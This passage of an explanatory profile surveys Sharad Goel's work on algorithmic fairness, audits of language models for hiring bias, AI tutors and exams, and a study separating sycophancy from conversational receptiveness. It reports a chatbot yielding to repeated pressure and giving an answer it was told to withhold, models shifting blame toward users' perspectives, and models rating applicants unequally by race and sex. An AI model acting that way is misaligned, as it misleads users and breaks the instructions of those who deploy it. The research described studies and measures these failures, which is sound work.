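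A defender of parity could answer that a gap is still a useful warning, even if equality is a bad target. A large gap gives auditors a reason to check the data and ask whether so many people need to be in jail. The example doesn't rule out this use, though auditors can't tell from the gap alone what is wrong.

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether ordinary people share Goel's view. In the study, 85 people rated imaginary models for predicting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three models trained on both races: one with 88% accuracy for everyone, one with 83% for everyone, and one that kept the original gap. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they saw no gap between the separate models, but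 when they saw one, they often judged the model that preserved it to be fairer.

This supports Goel less than it seems to. Keeping the gap leaves race B worse off than it would be with 88% accuracy for everyone, and it helps nobody, so participants may have been rating how natural each result seemed. Tong and her coauthors also recruited participants through an engineering department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. The paper is also inconsistent about the role of training data. Its abstract links acceptance of the gap to imbalances in the data, but its introduction reports that people found gaps that came from such imbalances less acceptable.

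Risk scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcome rate, whatever their group. Goel considers calibration desirable but much too weak as a definition of fairness. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. A dishonest designer could sort black defendants carefully into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but give every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores would be calibrated, yet the court would detain only black people. Banks did something similar with redlining, denying loans to creditworthy black applicants by judging them on their neighbourhood alone.

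Few supporters of calibration would say that it guarantees fairness, so this objection mainly applies to a claim they don't need to make. But it does show why an auditor has to know what information the designer left out, as well as the scores and outcomes. That is difficult to find out when a company keeps its model secret.

### Definitions based on cause and effect

Other researchers responded to problems like these with causal definitions, which depend on what would have happened if a decision or a person's race had been different. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), by Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Goel, examined these definitions using university admissions. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

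Their main theorem covers three definitions:

- **Counterfactual equalised odds:** among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each race, and it does the same among those who would not graduate.
- **Conditional principal fairness:** the college admits the same share of each race among applicants who match on selected details and on whether they would graduate if admitted and if rejected.
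- **Path-specific fairness:** changing an applicant's race would not change the admission rate through routes that the college considers illegitimate, such as the effect of unequal schooling on test scores.

For almost every population of applicants, if a policy satisfies one of these definitions of fairness, there is another policy with the same limit on places that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer. In the admissions example, the alternative produces more graduates and a more diverse group of students.

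The theorem holds only if the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and how to rank applicants of the same race, though they may disagree about how much diversity is worth. The value of admitting an applicant must also vary smoothly, without large clumps of people at exactly the same value, and every race must include someone worth admitting. For principal and path-specific fairness, the college must also compare a finite number of categories. Every race must be represented in all of them for principal fairness and in at least two for path-specific fairness.

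"Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that a population drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities has zero probability of being an exception. Under equalised odds, for example, an efficient policy has a threshold for each race. The number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates together determine those thresholds. The rates among non-graduates, which must also be equal, would then match only by coincidence.

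Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, in their example, path-specific fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores. The proof starts with the applicant who has the best chance of admission. The definition requires that chance to equal the average chance of the people this applicant might have been with another race. If those possible people include every test score, all of them must have the best chance too, because an average can equal the maximum only if every value does. The argument then extends to all applicants. If the college also considers age, which race does not affect, admission chances may vary with age but still not with test score. The result no longer holds if changing race would shift every score by the same fixed amount, but the researchers think real effects are rarely that uniform.

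The theorem will not persuade someone who values equal treatment for its own sake. Such a person might accept fewer graduates and less diversity in exchange for a fair procedure, but the theorem does not cover decision-makers with that preference. The better policies may also be illegal, because they can set a different threshold for each race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred American colleges from explicitly considering race. The theorem also depends on exact equality. If admission rates may differ by a few percentage points, a good policy can satisfy the definition across a range of populations. In later work, the authors argue that the criticism still broadly holds, which is plausible when groups differ a lot but less so when they are similar.

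*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a 2018 preprint, absorbed much of this work when it became a 117-page journal article (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023). Gaebler, Nilforoshan and Shroff joined as authors. The article groups definitions of fairness into two families instead of three. One limits how decisions affect disparities, and the other limits how protected traits affect decisions. Calibration is no longer a separate family because, in practice, scores that ignore a useful trait are usually miscalibrated. The article also puts more emphasis on comparing consequences, and its main example is diabetes screening instead of bail.

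Diabetes screening is a better example for the argument. The example starts from a recommendation to screen anyone with at least a 1.5% risk, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Screening 75% of each group would mean raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients, so some Asian patients would miss a useful test and some white patients would have an unnecessary one. A calculator that ignores race causes similar harm, because patients it scores at 1.5% actually have a 3% risk if they are Asian and a 1% risk if they are white. But screening mostly helps the person being screened, while detention harms one person to protect others, so a persuasive argument about diabetes does not settle what to do about bail.

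### Comparing consequences

Goel would instead predict what each policy would do and let people choose between the results. For example, a programme could pay for rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. One policy gives rides to 30% of one group and 10% of another, perhaps because the first group lives farther away, and gets 1,000 more people to court. Another gives rides to 20% of each group and gets 800 more people there. A parity rule would require the second policy. Goel wants the public to see that equal shares would mean 200 fewer people getting to court, and then decide whether equal shares are worth that loss.

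Someone could reasonably say yes, for instance because unequal shares would damage trust. *Learning to be Fair* (2021), which staff of the Santa Clara County public defender's office helped with, turns this approach into a method. The method involves asking people how they would make such trade-offs, then looking for the policy that best fits their answers. It is still hard to decide whose answers should count and to estimate consequences that nobody has measured. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that researchers can sometimes run randomised trials but at other times can only guess.

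Goel believes that algorithms generally predict better than unaided people but cannot determine how to weigh a decision's benefits against its harms. A judge who knows that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime must still decide whether to detain the person, and may treat a single parent differently because jail would also harm the children. The 2017 paper cites an experiment in Virginia that randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were less risky on average than those released elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but the experiment tested the guidelines and the tool together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from better predictions.

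Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that fairness is not a property of algorithms. Officials can use the same risk score to jail someone or to offer them a ride to court, so judging fairness requires looking at the whole system. Goel largely agrees, since he wants to separate the prediction from the policy. But Narayanan's argument also counts against treating a single threshold as fair in itself, because equal treatment at the threshold does little to show whether the court should be detaining people in the first place.

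Some researchers still see a use for formal measures. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes adding statistical tests so that random variation in small groups does not cause false alarms. Ferrara also wants researchers to study the networks and rankings that connect people, rather than treat each prediction separately.

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, goes further with a "substantive" approach that asks what social conditions made one group riskier and why an unfavorable decision does so much damage. For bail, that could lead to better housing and treatment, or to far less detention, before anyone argues about thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributed to the differences in reoffending, but reply that this does not make the risk estimates wrong and that altering the scores would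 not repair the damage. The 2017 paper also suggests detaining fewer people of every race and replacing jail with supervision in the community. A comparison of consequences could include all these reforms, but the paper's calculations fix the share of defendants detained at 30% and compare only ways of choosing them.

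## What has he worked on at Harvard Kennedy School?

Goel became a full professor at Harvard Kennedy School on 1 July 2021. His Kennedy School biography lists no computer science appointment at Harvard. He has taught a course called "Law, Order and Algorithms" and a six-week online course for executives, "Generative AI: How to Use It and Why It Matters". In spring 2026 he and the school's dean, the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, taught a new course in which 100 students built and tested AI tools for public problems.

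The Computational Policy Lab is now at Harvard too. Goel directs it with Alex Chohlas-Wood, his co-author on the Nashville study, and Charlotte Tuminelli is its executive director. Its work has expanded from criminal justice to education, health care and finance. In a June 2026 Harvard Kennedy School webinar, Goel said he had worked on criminal justice because he thought it needed more attention, and that he moves on as others take up a subject. By early 2024 he was building tools with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and testing such models for bias.

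### Do language models favour some job applicants?

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from each group, but a gap may only mean that one group's applicants are better qualified. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tried a correspondence experiment, which social scientists have long used on human employers. Researchers submit applications that are identical except for details, such as the name, that suggest the applicant's race or sex.

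The team obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They matched names, titles and pronouns to the assigned group, and picked the college at random from three similar Texas universities. They gave each model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and had it summarise the candidate's qualifications and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. As a check, the team asked the models to identify each candidate's race and sex. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

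The eight models, all versions available on 1 April 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four of Anthropic's Claude models and two from the French company Mistral. They rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones, although Mistral's models showed smaller racial gaps. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), calls the preference slight. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary from the study's funder, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports 11 models and differences that were often just a few percentage points.

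The pattern persisted when the team repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded instructions, with résumés alone, with a reminder to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and with the job moved to a mostly white district in West Virginia. Goel and his co-authors suspect that it comes from post-training, the stage at which developers try to correct a model's biases, but they did not test this. Other researchers have found gaps in the opposite direction, so an audit of one job and one set of models is weak evidence about others. Newer models have replaced these eight, so the method is now more useful than the numbers.

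A model could also pass this test and still discriminate, because swapping names would change nothing if the model inferred an applicant's group from other clues instead. Even after the team removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs, a simple statistical model could predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately.

### When hiding race or sex is not enough

Goel's race-blind charging software worked because the masked police reports revealed little about race, but university applications reveal much more. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from biased human judgements of such applications. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as correct. They then made a biased copy of the scores,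 adding $b$ points on average to men's and subtracting $b$ from women's.

They trained a model to predict the biased scores from embeddings, the long lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. To measure the bias it had learned, they presented each applicant once as a man and once as a woman. Their formula for the average gap in predicted scores, with the values they estimated, is

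$$\text{male version} - \text{female version} = -0.67 + 2b \times 0.912.$$

The 0.912 is how much the switch changes the estimated probability that the applicant is male, so the embeddings reveal sex almost completely. The −0.67 means the model slightly favoured women even when it learned from the original scores. The embeddings probably missed something relevant that differed between men and women, and the model used sex as a stand-in. When $b$ is 2.5, the male version scores about 3.9 points higher, and a programme that admits the top fifth takes almost no women.

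Removing names, pronouns and similar clues did not solve the problem, because a model given one man's application and one woman's could still tell which was which 81% of the time. Isley and his co-authors therefore listed 396 features based on what admissions officers look for, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of recommendations. They had a language model score each application on these features and based predictions only on those scores. The gap between male and female versions almost vanished. At every level of added bias, this model's top-ranked applicants included more women and had better original scores than those chosen by the other methods they tested.

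The test favours their method because the same admissions office helped write the list and supplied the scores that counted as correct. The artificial bias also depended only on sex. Real officers might undervalue public service because women do more of it, and a model trained on their scores would then undervalue it too. Isley and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which their method reduces but does not remove.

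American law forbids lenders to use race or sex when they price personal loans, but ignoring these traits can itself create a disparity. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), which Goel co-wrote, checked one online platform's prices using another of Gary Becker's ideas, that loans to every group should be about equally profitable if the lender judges risk accurately. Comparing profits largely avoids the infra-marginality problem that arises when comparing default rates, because riskier borrowers pay higher interest.

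The lender's annual return on 79,251 loans from 2019 was 7.7% for black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% for men and 9.1% for women. Black borrowers and men therefore seem to have paid less than their risk justified. These groups were among the riskiest, and the lender had set some of its highest profit targets for them, so a willingness to accept lower returns from safer customers would not explain the gaps.

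The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built their own model from the same data. Without race or sex, the model underestimated black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's. Adding both traits corrected the errors, but a lender that did so would break the law. Its approval rate for black applicants would also fall by about three percentage points, so the more accurate model would hurt one of the groups the law was meant to protect. The test would miss a lender that turned away good applicants from one group, and the researchers had to use race and sex inferred from names.

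### Tutors and exams

Goel's main teaching tool, PingPong, began as StatGPT, a chatbot for his statistics course. It answered questions about concepts but had instructions not to give away problem-set answers. Students surveyed found it supportive, easy to use and available at any time, according to Harvard's *Building an AI Slackbot to tutor students* (2024). Goel and the lab's developers then turned it into a web platform. A teacher writes a bot's instructions, uploads course documents and can read students' conversations with it, as Harvard Kennedy School explains. Some teachers use the bots as tutors, and others use them as opponents in a debate or negotiation. *PingPong*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, describes a pilot there.

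The survey shows that students liked the tutor, but not whether they learned more from it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) offers better evidence for letting teachers shape the technology. In that trial of 7,200 students over three semesters, instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The tools improved results on supervised, in-person exams, but the trial did not isolate the effect of PingPong.

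Goel has also tested whether AI can write exams. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, gave each course's syllabus and past assignments to OpenAI's o3-mini model, which wrote one multiple-choice question at a time. The same model then labelled each question good or bad, and some of the labelled questions became examples for the next attempt. It rejected a question about which mistakes would get a biochemistry report returned ungraded, because that tested the course's rules instead of biochemistry. Once there were 20 good questions, a final check removed any that were unsuitable and kept the hardest ten.

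In spring 2025, 1,208 students in 71 college classes took these exams. Another 478 students in 20 statistics classes answered questions that experts had written for a practice exam in Advanced Placement, an American programme of college-level courses for high school students. The researchers then fitted a standard model of test results:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

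Here $\theta$ is the student's ability, $\beta$ is the question's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. The average $\alpha$ was 1.3 for the AI's questions and 1.2 for the experts', a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's questions were easier, and students answered 60% of them correctly, compared with 39% of the experts'. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated ability that reflects real differences between students. At the ability level they measured best, the AI exams had an average reliability of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the experts' exams.

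These are good results for ten-question tests that a computer can write for almost any course, but the comparison with the experts' questions is rough. The researchers did not assign the exams at random, and only statistics classes took the experts' questions. To put all the students on one scale, the researchers used a test from the start of the semester and assumed that ability stayed constant until the end, even though the courses were meant to improve it. If the classes with AI exams learned more than the others, the AI questions would look easier than they were.

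### Is a considerate model a sycophantic one?

At the June 2026 webinar, Goel showed ChatGPT's study mode, which is supposed to guide students without solving problems for them. He asked for help with some algebra and kept demanding the answer until the chatbot, after a few refusals, gave it to him. He used the example to introduce the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. He called it the field's most consequential open problem. He then asked whether such failures were an existential risk and answered, without estimating how likely a catastrophe is, that versions of them "can in fact lead to really, really bad consequences".

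When a model abandons its own judgement to suit the user, for example by giving in to pressure, researchers call it substantive sycophancy. They also study social sycophancy, which includes praise, validation and vague or indirect criticism. In September 2026, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) argued that measures of social sycophancy also penalise conversational receptiveness, which is valuable language that shows thoughtful engagement with another person's view, with or without agreement. Goel is an author, as is Julia Minson, a Harvard psychologist who helped to develop the idea of conversational receptiveness.

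If a user likes a poem that a model would otherwise judge to be bad, a sycophantic model calls the poem excellent, while a receptive one can say that it understands the poem's appeal but sees serious flaws. The receptive model has kept its judgement, but its reply still contains the validation that a test for social sycophancy is designed to detect.

To see how often this happens, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose top-ranked comment said yes, and also collected replies from GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. In each reply that found the user at fault, they counted how many of four signs of social sycophancy appeared: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and a positive tone. The first three signs came from ELEPHANT, a test by Cheng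 and colleagues, and the fourth from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. The researchers used a language model to score receptiveness separately, based on features such as hedging and acknowledging the other person's view.

The two scores correlated at 0.64, and the relationship appeared in the human comments and in every model's replies. Some of the correlation follows by definition, since validation and positivity appear on both lists. The receptiveness score is also rough, correlating at only 0.48 with human ratings.

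The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments to be more receptive without changing their verdicts. Receptiveness rose by 1.50 standard deviations, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The sycophancy scores rose sharply anyway. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the replies still told people they were wrong.

A preregistered experiment tested whether receptiveness is worth having. In it, 200 people each compared five pairs of replies. Each pair contained an original and a more receptive version with the same verdict. Half of the 100 originals were human comments and half came from models.

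| Average preference for the receptive version | Human originals | Model originals |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in quality rating (seven-point scale) | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Which reply the user would listen to (−2 to 2) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Whose advice the participant would seek (−2 to 2) | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Participants who thought the user was in the wrong showed the same preference, so sympathy for the user does not explain it. But the gain for the models' replies is tiny. They were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human replies, which leaves less to improve. The experiment is therefore a stronger reason to keep models receptive than to make them more so.

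There is also a case for the measures the paper criticises. A reply can do harm without changing its verdict if it softens a criticism until the user misses it, or validates feelings that rest on a false belief. Cheng and colleagues also use human replies as a benchmark for how much accommodation is appropriate, instead of treating all warmth as a fault. People's preferences are a doubtful guide, because earlier research found that people also like replies that blame them less. Isley and colleagues answer that their experiment held the verdict fixed, so participants could not have been rewarding a more lenient one, but they could still have been rewarding a comfortable tone. The participants were also guessing whether a stranger would listen, and nobody measured whether the advice changed anyone's behaviour. A fair test would follow people who had asked for advice themselves.

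The paper does offer a better way to detect substantive sycophancy. The researchers gave each model the same conflict twice, once in the user's words and once in a neutral third-person account, and compared how much it blamed the user. The score is

$$P(\text{more blame in the neutral version}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{equal blame}).$$

A score of 0.5 means the user's perspective makes no difference on average, though shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. GPT, Claude and Gemini scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama scored 0.56.

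Telling a model to be more receptive also raised its deference score, from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini. The proposed fix has the model write its reply first, then use a tool to rewrite it while staying faithful to the original judgement. With this method, receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, while their deference scores ended at 0.48 and 0.50. The researchers tested it only on moral advice and against one kind of pressure, the user's side of a conflict. The results do not show that the models would resist someone who repeatedly insists on a false claim or, like Goel's impatient student, keeps asking for the answer.

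### AI for neglected public problems

Goel considers generative AI the most consequential technological advance of his lifetime, but he does not expect the market to direct it to the problems that matter most. At the webinar, he called many social problems "boring", meaning that solving them would help many people but make little money. He calls this a market failure, and wants universities to support projects that address these problems until governments or charities can run them.

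One of the lab's projects is with Maryland, which had a backlog of more than 70,000 unemployment insurance issues. The lab is building an assistant to help staff apply the rules, and a simulator in which new staff can practise interviews. When an audience member asked whether staff would gradually stop using their own judgement, Goel said nobody knew. He plans small pilots and then a randomised trial, but warned that a short trial could miss a slow loss of skill. He has the same worry about his own engineers. They write code ten times as fast with AI, he said, but the junior ones may never learn the skills they need to use it well.

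For young children, he favours pen and paper and conversation over AI. In keeping with that view, the lab's project in India gives a voice bot to teachers, not pupils. Teachers describe their lessons for the first five years of school to the bot on WhatsApp, and it produces worksheets and suggests more interactive ways to teach. The lab's partner in the project is a nonprofit that reaches more than 100,000 teachers.
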